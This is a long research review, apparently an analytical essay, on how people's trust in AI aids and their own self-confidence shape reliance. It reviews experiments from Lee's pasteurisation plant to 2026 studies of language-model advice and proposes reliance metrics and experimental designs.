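How often to ask for ratings depends on the research question. Studying how people react to single mistakes calls for a rating on every trial, but *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* based its planned tests on ratings people gave before using the algorithm, which makes sense for studying their initial expectations.

Participants should also know what their partner is, since people may treat a computer differently if they think it is a person. Every group should read the same neutral description of the partner. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people were more likely to change their answers when the description of a decision aid inspired more confidence, whether the aid was human or AI.

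If the groups must read different instructions, the timing of the effect can help show whether the wording caused it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes withheld advice, and the instructions described this behaviour favourably. An effect of the instructions alone should have appeared before the AI first withheld advice, but at that stage experts using it accepted advice only 3.9 percentage points more often than experts in the control group. The check is clever but weak here, because the reported p-value of 0.784 implies a margin of error of nearly 30 points.

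### Scores for appropriate reliance

The earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions shows how the scores differ. The AI alone was right on 32 questions, the person alone on 12, both on 48 and neither on 8. As before, the person accepts 4 of the AI's 12 wrong suggestions. Suppose they also accept 20 of its 32 corrections and never change an answer the AI agrees with.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
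|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | (48 + 20 + 8) ÷ 100 | 76% |
| Agreement with the AI | (48 + 8 + 20 + 4) ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Switching after disagreement | 24 ÷ 44 | 55% |
| Over-reliance, out of all wrong advice | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Under-reliance, out of all correct advice | 12 ÷ 80 | 15% |
| Relative AI reliance | 20 ÷ 32 | 63% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 ÷ 12 | 67% |

Agreement and switching measure how much people follow the AI, but not whether they should. The usual rates of over- and under-reliance take correctness into account, but they include questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of the person's mistakes that they correct when the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of their right answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the usual rates, ten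 used the relative ones, and two used a "dominance" approach to assess whether the AI's influence helps or harms. In this example, the AI's influence corrects 20 wrong answers and makes 4 right answers wrong.

The relative scores are better for most experiments because they include only the questions on which advice could have made a difference. But they still depend on how each choice turned out, so someone who sensibly follows an AI with a 90% chance of being right scores worse when the AI is wrong.

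*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right. It defines over-reliance as choosing the AI's answer more often than this decision-maker would when the person and the AI disagree, and under-reliance as choosing it less often.

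Suppose the person can tell apart two kinds of question among the 44 disagreements in the example. The AI is right on 28 of the 30 ordinary questions, and the person is right on 10 of the 14 unusual ones. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the ordinary questions and the person on the unusual ones, and would get 86 answers right, compared with 80 for the AI alone. They would follow the AI in 68% of disagreements. The actual person follows it in only 55%, so they under-rely on it, even though their over-reliance is 60% by the usual score.

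The method also separates two causes of the shortfall. Someone who followed the AI on only 24 questions, but chose them as well as possible, could expect about 80.8 right answers. This person got 76. Of the 10 answers lost, about 5.2 are due to following the AI too rarely (*reliance loss*) and 4.8 to following it on the wrong questions (*discrimination loss*). To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 6 answers that the ideal decision-maker gains over the AI alone. Making this person more willing to follow the AI would reduce only the reliance loss.

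The drawback is that researchers must estimate how likely each adviser is to be right on each kind of question. This takes a lot of data, so the method suits a whole session better than a stretch of ten trials. The relative scores are simpler for following changes over time, although they ignore the 56 questions on which the person and the AI agreed. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) avoids this problem by measuring how much people's confidence in their answer rises when an adviser agrees and falls when the adviser disagrees. This measures how much the advice influenced people, but not whether that influence was justified.

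### A worked design

Suppose a team wants to know how quickly people notice that an AI has become less accurate, and whether asking them about their confidence changes what they do. The team recruits 360 people to judge whether two photographs show the same person. Each judgement takes seconds and has a checkable answer, and the team chooses pairs that people get right about 75% of the time. The AI is a real face-recognition program. The team controls its accuracy by selecting pairs that it actually got right or wrong, as Kim and colleagues did with pills.

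Each participant judges 20 pairs alone and then 100 with the AI. Participants know that their partner is a computer program that makes mistakes, but not how many. For half of the participants, the AI is right on 40 of the first 50 pairs and on only 30 of the last 50. For the other half, it is right on 40 of each 50, and this group shows how ratings and behaviour drift when the AI's accuracy stays the same.

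On every trial with the AI, people give a first answer, see the AI's answer, give a final answer and learn which answer was right. All of them earn money for correct final answers. Each half of the sample contains three groups of 60, which differ only in what happens between the first answer and the advice:

| Group | Before the advice appears |
|---|---|
| Rating | Types the chance, from 0 to 100, that their own answer is right and the chance that the AI's is |
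| Betting | Types the same two numbers and earns money if they are accurate |
| Unprompted | Waits for about as long as the ratings take |

For the betting group, a stated chance p (written as a fraction) earns 1 − (1 − p)² points if the answer is right and 1 − p² if it is wrong. Someone with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.76 points for saying 60%, but only 0.72 for saying 80%. Honest reports therefore earn the most points on average, at least for people who don't mind risk. To discourage people from hedging one report against the other, the computer awards points for only one of the two on each trial, chosen at random. People bet separately on each trial because the task doesn't suit a continuous wager.

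To measure *lag*, the team takes the average confidence in the AI among people whose AI didn't get worse and subtracts the average among people whose AI did, on each trial. Lag is the number of trials after the AI's accuracy falls until this difference reaches half of its average size over the last ten trials. People can have a long lag even if they are paying attention. A Bayesian who started at 0.7 with S = 10, and who assumed that the AI's accuracy never changes, would be at 0.78 when it fell and still at 0.70 after fifty more trials in which the AI was right only 60% of the time. Someone who gave each result 90% of the weight of the next one would move halfway to the AI's new accuracy in about seven trials. The team should compare people with both of these models.

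They report the share of ratings that moved after an AI error, the average movement among those ratings, and the average across all ratings, counting those that didn't move as zero. If 40% of ratings move by an average of 10 points, the overall average change is 4 points. No single one of these numbers shows both how many ratings moved and how far they moved.

The measure of over-reliance is how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, each person in the falling half has about 7 or 8 opportunities to do this before the fall and 15 after it. Ten trials after the fall give only about 3 opportunities per person, so the curve over time has to be a group average. Over all the trials after the fall, each group of 60 has about 900 opportunities. If the trials were independent, that would be enough to measure a difference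 between two groups to within about 4 percentage points. The real margin will be wider, because choices made by the same person resemble each other.

The case for ratings would be strongest if participants who gave ratings and those who weren't asked for them were equally accurate and over-relied on the AI equally often, within a margin the team set beforehand. Ratings of the AI should also fall soon after its accuracy does, and predict which participants stop following it. If paying participants for accuracy didn't change their ratings, there would be little reason to prefer bets to ratings.

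Bets would be the better measure if the paid reports changed more often and sooner than the unpaid ones and predicted people's choices better, without making people behave differently from the unprompted group. This would also suggest that many of the zero changes in ordinary ratings come from people not bothering to report small ones. If the paid reports changed just as little, the beliefs themselves may well be slow to change.

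The case for inferring confidence without asking would be stronger if both reporting groups behaved differently from the unprompted one, or if people began to resist the AI's mistakes several trials before their ratings fell. But the team would still have to show that response times, mouse movements and choices can predict both confidence ratings for new people. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from such features of the interaction, and none was accurate enough to identify when trust was low or high.

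People might also report, in both ratings and bets, that the AI has got worse, but still follow its mistakes as often as before. A better measure of confidence wouldn't solve that problem, because they would already know the AI was less reliable and be following it for some other reason.

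## Whether people rely on the AI when they trust it more than themselves

The best-known explanation of reliance doesn't easily account for people who keep following an AI after noticing that it has got worse. According to this explanation, people compare their confidence in the machine with their confidence in themselves and give the job to whichever they rate higher. Researchers call this the "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis. It amounts to a *confidence-gap rule*, in which who does the task depends on whether the gap is positive or negative.

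Anyone who wants right answers and believes their own ratings should rely on the AI when they trust it more than themselves. Suppose a participant gives themselves a 70% chance of being right and the AI 75%. If their mistakes are independent, the participant should expect the AI to be right in 56% of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions. They should therefore follow the AI when they disagree, and stop doing so once their self-confidence passes 75%.

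A weak version of the rule predicts only that people rely on the AI more as their trust in it rises relative to their self-confidence. A strong version predicts that they switch between relying on themselves and relying on the AI at the point where trust and self-confidence are equal, and that nothing else about the two matters. Most experiments can test only the weak version, because a trust rating of 60 and a self-confidence rating of 60 may not represent the same level of confidence.

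The rule also has practical uses. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) describes a scheme by Saeidi and Wang that adjusts drones' level of autonomy to keep the gap between trust and self-confidence within set limits. If the rule is wrong, such a system will hand over control at the wrong moments.

### The pasteurisation plant

The first evidence that people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves came from research on factory automation, with no AI involved. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to make it safe. Operators could leave each of three controllers on automatic or run it by hand. The plant had both transient and continuous faults. After each trial, operators rated their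 trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control. Lee measured reliance as the share of automatic control.

In the first experiment, a fault affected trust for several trials, even if the fault itself was brief. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work. Lee and Neville Moray, who supervised the dissertation, published a model of this in 1994. In the form that Williams and colleagues give, it is

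use(t) = φ × use(t − 1) + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence)(t) + A₂ × bias + noise.

Use(t) is the percentage of automatic control on trial t. The first term carries over part of the previous trial's use, and φ sets how much. The second is the confidence gap multiplied by a weight, A₁. The third is the operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control, regardless of the ratings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ is 0.7, A₁ is 0.3 and the bias term contributes 15 points. An operator with no gap between trust and self-confidence settles at 50% automatic control. If a fault then lowers the gap to −40 and it stays there, use of automatic control falls to 38% on the next trial, 30% on the one after and eventually 10%. Someone who looked only at the first trial after the fault would see less than a third of the total drop and would greatly underestimate the fault's effect.

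The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. These figures are for the whole equation, which includes past use. If each value in a series is φ times the previous value plus noise, the previous value accounts for φ² of the variance. A φ of 0.78 would give 61%, and a φ of 0.93 would give 86.5%. The model could therefore have fit just as well if operators tended to leave the switches as they were and confidence had no effect.

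Confidence probably did contribute. According to Williams and colleagues, Lee and Moray built the gap between trust and self-confidence into the model after finding that it correlated strongly with the use of automatic control. In the third experiment, Lee also found that the model still described operators' behaviour when the faults were different, and that the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so the bias term did more than improve the fit. But to learn how much the gap explains, we would need to compare the model's fit with and without it, and the published range doesn't allow that comparison.

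The fourth experiment, which tracked where operators got their information, showed that they checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. An operator who doubts a controller can also keep it on and watch it, which is a third option that the rule leaves out.

In Gao and Lee's later model (2006), as Williams and colleagues describe it, the inertia is in the operator's preference, which equals trust minus self-confidence. The preference moves part of the way towards the latest evidence on each occasion, and the operator switches only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose the preference starts at +30 in favour of automation, new evidence points to −20, and the preference closes a fifth of the remaining distance each time. It turns negative on the fifth occasion, but if the threshold for returning to manual control is −10, the operator doesn't switch until the eighth. Until then, they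 keep using a machine that they already trust less than themselves. At least in this version, continued reliance despite a negative preference therefore doesn't disprove the rule that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves, though the rule predicts less the further the threshold is from zero.

### Letting trust and self-confidence affect each other

All of these models compare trust and self-confidence by subtracting one from the other. Williams and colleagues doubted that this was enough, citing one experiment in which people relied on a system despite trusting it less than themselves, and another suggesting that operators with high trust and high self-confidence prefer more automation. They also suspected that trust and self-confidence affect each other, for example when a player who wins with help has to decide who deserves the credit.

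In the experiment, 340 people played an online game in which the mouse steered a penguin around six obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", and after each round they rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100. The assistant, which had no intelligence, multiplied the player's mouse movements by a fixed number between 0.7 and 1.5, so it steadied some players and made others oversteer. The number changed after round five.

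In the model, a player is in one of four hidden states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. Three inputs move the player between states: whether collisions rose, fell or stayed the same, whether the round took more or less time, and which of three ranges the assistant's number fell in. The chance that each belief will be high next depends on the current levels of both, which the researchers call coupling. With 18 combinations of inputs, the model has 152 numbers to estimate. The researchers fitted them to the players' choices and self-confidence ratings, and kept the trust ratings to check the result.

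The measure of fit was the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For reliance, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen round in which the player used the assistant than to one in which the player didn't. The coupled model's AUC for reliance was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the plain difference between the two ratings. The coupled model's AUC was 0.69 for trust and 0.62 for self-confidence.

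The gap rule's score of 0.58 is poor for a rule with such a reputation, but the comparison favored the coupled model. That model had 152 fitted numbers, and the researchers scored it on the same 340 people whose data they had used to fit it, although a separate test on held-out halves of the data gave little sign of overfitting. The gap rule had no fitted numbers, and it left out past use and personal bias, both of which Lee and Moray had considered necessary. Their full equation would have been a fairer comparison. Williams and colleagues themselves say they can't tell from the AUC which feature of their model made the difference.

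Their stronger argument comes from how often players used the assistant in each hidden state. The prediction column shows what we would expect under the gap rule.

| Trust | Self-confidence | Prediction of the gap rule | Use of the assistant in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Rare | 10% |
| Low | Low | In between | 51% |
| High | High | In between | 89% |
| High | Low | Most common | About 50% |

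The last row shows that players who trusted the assistant and doubted themselves chose whether to use it more or less at random. This is surprising, because they should have used it the most. The researchers conclude that people with low self-confidence behave more randomly.

When self-confidence was low, the model's high-trust and low-trust states may not reflect a real difference in trust. The researchers labelled the hidden states by how often players in each one used the assistant, but players with low self-confidence used it about half the time in both states, so there was almost nothing to tell the two apart. The model also tends to switch players between them. Players with low trust and low self-confidence had at least a 98% chance of moving to high trust after a worse round, and under the weakest assistance they had a 99.8% chance of doing so after a better one. Williams and colleagues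 suggest that players blamed themselves for the bad round and credited the assistant for the good one. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but trust that rises after both better and worse rounds looks more like an artefact.

The players' own ratings are easier to interpret. Players with high trust in the assistant used it more than players with low trust. Among players with low trust, those who also had low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistant than those with high self-confidence, as the gap rule predicts. But players who rated both highly also used the assistant a lot, which counts against the strong version of the rule because the gap between their trust and their self-confidence was not especially large.

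The two ratings also rose and fell together. With performance and use of the assistant held constant, 100 extra points of self-confidence were associated with about 34 extra points of trust. Subtracting one rating from the other removes whatever they have in common, such as the effect of a good mood or a habit of choosing high numbers. This helps if the shared part is noise, but it loses useful information if people leave the assistant on partly because they feel good about the whole arrangement.

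### A driving model with no self-confidence in it

If reliance really depended on a comparison with oneself, a model that left out self-confidence should do badly. In December 2025, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, presented one for drivers of a self-driving car. Its three states are trust, perceived risk and mental workload. Each changes from second to second according to an equation of the same form, here for trust:

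T(k + 1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c.

The input d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number a sets how much of the old level persists, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a steady drift. Each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload, and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. This gives 12 numbers per driver.

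Sixteen drivers took one continuous trip in a simulator and could turn the automation on or off at any time. The automation never made a mistake, though the drivers didn't know that. They rated all three states from 0 to 100 when the simulation paused at intersections. In construction zones, trust tended to fall and perceived risk tended to rise.

The model matched the drivers' use of the automation more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16. For three of those 13, however, no state ever crossed its threshold, so the model predicted that the driver would never change their use of the automation. That prediction was right 90% of the time for one of them and 100% for the other two. Among the remaining drivers, trust was involved for nine, perceived risk for five (two drivers had both), and workload for one.

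For the seven drivers the model fitted best, the researchers then estimated the model's parameters from the first half of the trip and used them to predict the second. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of the drivers and fell to 67%, 41% and 36% for the others. In the best case, the model used seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving to predict all three times one driver took over in the second half.

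This doesn't refute the gap rule. Over a short trip, a driver's confidence in their own driving may hardly change. In that case, the gap changes only with trust, and "trust above a personal threshold" is the same rule as "trust above self-confidence". Before the main trip, the researchers asked drivers to rate their ability to handle the simulator and the construction zone. If drivers who rated themselves higher also had higher thresholds, that would be good evidence for the gap rule, even though the model doesn't include self-confidence.

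### Chess, trusses and who gets the blame

The opposite simplification leaves out confidence in the AI. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, concluded from a chess experiment that whether people accepted an AI's suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves rather than in the AI.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the full procedure in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*. A hundred people who knew the rules of chess solved 30 puzzles after three practice puzzles. On each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether that move was advantageous. They then answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and the same question about the AI, on five-point scales. Good suggestions were a chess engine's top choice, and bad ones were its seventh, which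 always left the player worse off. For half of the participants, 80% of suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The order was reversed for the other half, and neither group was told about the change.

Bad advice from the AI lowered people's confidence in themselves. Chong and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people blame themselves for the AI's errors and then rely on it more. The gap rule allows for this, since a fall in self-confidence widens the gap just as a rise in trust does.

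The feedback may have encouraged the mistake because it covered only the final move. Someone who gave up a good move for the AI's bad one learned that the result was bad, but not that their own first move had been good. They could have worked out that the AI was at fault, since it had suggested the losing move, but they had also chosen to play it. People might blame themselves less if they saw feedback on both moves.

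I would be a mistake to conclude from this study that confidence in the AI never matters.

Both questions were about general ability, and people answered them after the previous puzzle, before they saw the next suggestion. When they accepted or rejected a move, they could look at it on the board. Their confidence in that particular move may have affected their decision a great deal without affecting their five-point rating of the AI as a chess player.

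The same team's other experiment had a different result. A hundred mechanical-engineering students designed trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up bridges and roofs, with suggestions from an AI whose accuracy also switched after problem 20, from 80% to 20% or the reverse. According to the Carnegie Mellon University project page *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, students accepted more suggestions when they were more confident in the AI and fewer when they were more confident in themselves, as the gap rule predicts. Self-confidence also followed a different pattern in this experiment. The AI's accuracy did not affect it at first, but it fell when the accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved.

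*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) compared the students with one another over the first 20 truss problems. Students with less self-confidence generally accepted more suggestions from the poor AI, but there was no detectable relationship with the good AI. Perhaps most students rated the good AI so far above themselves that small differences in self-confidence didn't matter. Students' actual skill was unrelated to how often they accepted suggestions from either AI, so if they were comparing themselves with the AI, they weren't doing it accurately.

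### The evidence from 2026

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides the clearest recent evidence for the self-confidence half of the rule. In the 206 disagreements described earlier, the 27 people solving visual puzzles adopted the AI's answer less often when they were surer of their own. Each extra point on the five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of adopting it by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Odds are the chance of adopting the answer divided by the chance of not adopting it, so someone with a 50% chance at one level of confidence would have a 37% chance at the next level up.

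The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the effect isn't only due to confident people having better answers. But it doesn't distinguish a person switching less on the puzzles they feel sure about from confident people switching less in general. Only the first is the moment-to-moment weighing that the rule describes. The researchers also didn't ask participants how confident they were in the AI. They told everyone that it had been right about 76% of the time, which probably kept that confidence fairly steady.

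Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked people about their confidence in both themselves and the AI, and the results seem to contradict the rule. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with a language model's answers, four of which were right. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other three groups also saw one measure of the model's uncertainty, which covered the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. People in all four groups rated themselves above the model, by between 0.57 and 1.04 points on a five-point scale. They still gave the same answer as the model 66% to 73% of the time.

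However, this experiment didn't measure the gap that the rule refers to, which is the difference between people's confidence in the model and in themselves before they decide. People rated their confidence in their final answer, after reading the model's answer and, in many cases, searching the web. Someone who accepts the model's answer and then confirms it will be surer of it than they were of the model. The experiment also didn't record what people would have answered before seeing the model's answer, so some may have agreed with it without relying on it.

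Comparing the groups gives stronger evidence against the gap rule, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step lowered self-confidence from 4.25 to 3.96 and gave the smallest gap of the four groups, but agreement with the model stayed at 67%. Showing it for each word raised agreement from 67% to 73% without detectably changing people's confidence in themselves or in the model. The gap rule predicts neither result, though the effects are small and the researchers collected the confidence ratings late.

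*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examines two kinds of decisions about relying on AI, made by teams in 24 trivia matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, an AI could answer for the team without first showing the players its answer, unless they had muted it. On others, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

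Gor and colleagues report that confidence did not strongly predict switching. They appear to mean the confidence scores that the AIs displayed, not the players' confidence in the AIs. Players had good reason to ignore the scores, because when humans and AIs disagreed, picking an answer by the score worked little better than chance. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers. The main reason was agreement between the AIs (55%), followed by the players' own knowledge (35%). The displayed scores accounted for 2%.

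The players' own confidence seems to have mattered more. When they had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. That fits the rule, although a team with no answer would take a suggestion from almost anyone. Agreement between the AIs also fits the rule if it made players more confident in the shared answer. Since nobody asked the players, we can't tell whether agreement raised their confidence or was a shortcut they used instead. The strongest predictor of muting was the AI's recent accuracy.

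### Prediction, causation and a deciding test

Nearly all of this evidence shows that confidence predicts reliance, which may be enough for a designer who wants to know when a user is about to take over from the AI. But a designer who plans to change reliance by changing confidence needs to know that confidence affects reliance, and the two could be correlated for several other reasons.

Relying on an AI can also affect how much people trust it. In the penguin game, trust was 29 points higher after rounds with the assistant switched on, with performance and self-confidence held constant. Players who trusted the assistant were presumably more likely to switch it on, but using it may also have raised their trust, or they may have rated it highly to justify their choice. In their work on advice from generative AI, Colombatto and colleagues distinguish *prospective* confidence, which feeds into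 a decision, from *retrospective* confidence, which results from it. A rating after each round is both, since it follows one choice and precedes the next.

A hard question can also lower people's self-confidence and, separately, make them rely on the AI more, because working out the answer alone takes more effort. People may also respond to the advice itself. In the medical experiment, people who saw no uncertainty display agreed with the model on 83% of the questions it got right and 52% of those it got wrong. They could check its answers, and what they found could have changed both their confidence ratings and their decisions.

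One equation can hold the gap rule and its rivals together:

log-odds of following = b + k₁ × confidence in the AI − k₂ × self-confidence + h × followed last time + q × advice is right.

If the gap rule is right, k₁ and k₂ will be equal and clearly above zero, even with the other terms included. The chess result corresponds to a k₁ near zero. If people rely on the AI mainly out of habit, h will be large and both k's will shrink towards zero. If they mainly judge the advice on its merits, q will be large instead.

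The earlier example of two people with the same gap illustrates the contrast. Ann rates her confidence in the AI at 90 and in herself at 80, while Bob rates his confidence in the AI at 60 and in himself at 50.

| What drives reliance | Who follows the AI more often |
|---|---|
| The confidence gap | Neither |
| Confidence in the AI alone | Ann |
| Self-confidence alone | Bob |
| Habit | Whoever followed it more before |
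| Quality of the advice | Whoever gets better advice |

Comparing people like Ann and Bob would show only a correlation, because they may differ in other ways. An experiment could settle the question by raising people's confidence in themselves and in the AI by the same amount in a randomly chosen group, for example by giving them easy practice questions and letting them watch the AI do equally well. Under the gap rule, their reliance shouldn't change. If it rose, confidence in the AI would count for more than self-confidence, and if it fell, self-confidence would count for more. The behavior of the penguin players who rated both highly and kept the assistant on suggests that reliance would rise, at least for that kind of task.

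Researchers could test separately for habit by making some people use the AI for ten trials and others work alone, showing both groups the same results, and then letting everyone choose. If the first group then chose the AI more often despite giving the same confidence ratings, the difference would be due to habit. Researchers could also remove the influence of the advice itself by having people decide whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer, as the trivia players did when they muted an AI.

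Some of the data for a first attempt already exist. *Script and Data* (Suffel, 2025) provides round-by-round records from a simplified air-traffic-control task in which people looked for possible conflicts between aircraft, saw an AI's advice and could revise their decision. The records include separate ratings of self-confidence, the AI's perceived accuracy and trust, along with whether people agreed with the advice. Researchers could use them to compare how well reliance is predicted by the gap between people's confidence in the AI and in themselves, by each confidence alone and by past behaviour. But the experiment varied only the algorithm's errors, so the data provide much weaker evidence about what would happen if self-confidence changed and the AI stayed the same.

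## Whether confidence follows the accuracy of the person and the AI

People who rely on the AI when they rate it above themselves, and otherwise on themselves, will do well only if both ratings are roughly accurate. One view is that these ratings become more accurate with experience. Strickland et al. (2024) describe models that predict how people learn a machine's reliability as they see whether each of its decisions was correct. Another view is that people form an impression early, or bring one with them, and mostly keep it.

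Researchers can hardly decide between these views using an experiment in which the machine's accuracy never changes. In the picture-memory experiment, for example, people whose aid was right more often finished with more trust in it, but they could have settled on that level of trust after ten trials or after forty. To tell the views apart, researchers have to change the machine's accuracy during the experiment and see whether people's confidence in it changes too.

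### An aid that gets better or worse

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have tested this several times with a simple automated aid. In each of 300 trials, split into six blocks, people see a pattern of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. They decide which colour there is more of, with a recommendation from the aid. For one group, the aid is right 50% of the time in the first block, no better than guessing, and improves by 10 percentage points a block until it makes no mistakes. For the other group, it starts out perfect and falls to 50%. Every ten trials, people use sliders to rate their trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability.

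Rittenberg and colleagues published the first of these experiments, *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability*, in 2024. Holland, Perry and Neyedli followed with *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* the same year, and Holland and Neyedli published *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* in 2025. The papers report different results from similar designs.

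| Experiment | When the advice appeared | Feedback | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Before the image | None | Fell in both groups |
| Holland and colleagues | After the person's first answer | None | No detectable change, and no difference between groups |
| Holland and Neyedli | After the image, before the only answer | After every trial | Higher for people who started with the perfect aid, with no detectable change |

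Rittenberg and colleagues studied 98 people, mostly students. When the aid got worse, participants' trust started high and fell after a delay. Their trust also fell when the aid got better, even though its accuracy rose from chance to perfect.

A follow-up suggests that the aid's poor start explains the earlier result. Another 49 people began with an aid that was right 70% of the time and improved by 10 points a block until it was perfect, and their trust rose. The earlier group went through the same sequence in its last four blocks, after 100 trials with an aid that was right 50% or 60% of the time. This is good evidence that a bad first impression lasts, but the comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the two groups at different times instead of assigning people at random. Oddly, people who started with the 70% aid trusted it less in the first block than the earlier group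 had trusted an aid that was right 50% of the time.

That oddity is less surprising given that nobody learned which answers were right, so people could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them. Suppose someone would be right on 70% of trials alone, and their mistakes are independent of the aid's. An aid that guesses agrees with them on 50% of trials, one that is right 70% of the time agrees on 58%, and a perfect one agrees on 70%. A 50-point rise in the aid's accuracy therefore raises agreement by only 20 points, and the perfect aid seems wrong on 30% of trials. In this experiment, even agreement was a poor guide, because people saw the advice before they saw the image.

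Holland and colleagues had people answer before the advice appeared, so they could measure reliance directly, as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid worsened. Switching rose by about 2 percentage points a block with the improving aid (p = 0.15) and fell by about 3 with the worsening one (p = 0.05). The two trends clearly differ from each other, but neither clearly differs from zero, which is weaker evidence than the abstract suggests when it says that reliance followed the aid's reliability.

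Even if people do switch to the aid's answer more often as the aid improves, that wouldn't show that they had noticed the improvement. Someone who is right 70% of the time is wrong in 30% of their disagreements with an aid that guesses, and in all of their disagreements with a perfect aid. If people tend to feel less sure of their wrong answers, and switch when they feel unsure, they will switch in a larger share of disagreements as the aid improves, even if they have learned nothing about it.

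In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, 80 people saw the correct answer after every trial, so they had what they needed to follow the aid's accuracy. Their 30 trust ratings still didn't follow it. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, apparently even in the last block, when it was guessing and the other group's aid was perfect. (The paper's discussion says at one point that trust decreased in both groups. The reported tests show no such change, and the same discussion says elsewhere that trust did not change, so the statistics are the better guide.)

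A lasting difference between the groups isn't in itself a failure to learn, even if it looks like first impressions prevailed. The table shows what someone would believe if they counted every result they had seen equally.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving aid, current accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Improving aid, average so far | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
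| Worsening aid, current accuracy | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Worsening aid, average so far | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% |

This person would learn from every trial and still think more highly of the worsening aid until the end. But the gap between the two groups would shrink from 50 points to zero, and Holland and Neyedli found no sign that it shrank.

Their analysis may not have been sensitive enough to detect a gradual shift. The tests have 452 degrees of freedom, which is roughly a count of independent observations, although only 80 people took part. The analysis seems to have treated ratings by the same person as if they came from different people. The difference between the groups would probably remain after correcting for this. But this kind of analysis compares each person's change over time with the differences between people, which are usually larger, so it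 can miss a gradual shift. People also often keep the same rating when their belief has changed only a little.

Small changes in an aid's accuracy are hard to notice. A drop from 80% to 70% adds five mistakes in 50 trials, but two 50-trial blocks would differ by at least five mistakes about 30% of the time by chance, even if the aid had a constant 75% chance of being right. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, also found that people's perceptions of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the probabilities implied.

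People's performance did follow the aid's reliability, more strongly in the group whose aid got worse. Holland and Neyedli suspect that people who began with a perfect aid became complacent and stopped checking it. That is plausible, but the pattern could arise without anyone changing their behaviour. Someone who accepts the aid's advice on a fixed share of trials will get more answers right when the aid improves, even if they don't notice the improvement, and the effect is stronger when that share is larger.

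### Learning what an AI's confidence scores mean

People learned much faster in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, March 2026). In this experiment, 200 people watched moving dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and a score for how confident the AI was. They judged whether the AI was correct, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could use only the score to judge.

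The AI was right half the time for every participant, but the relationship between its confidence scores and its accuracy varied. In the standard version, the AI was usually right when its score was above 50%. That threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and about 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed version, a low score usually meant that the AI was right. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of the answers correctly.

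| The AI's scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

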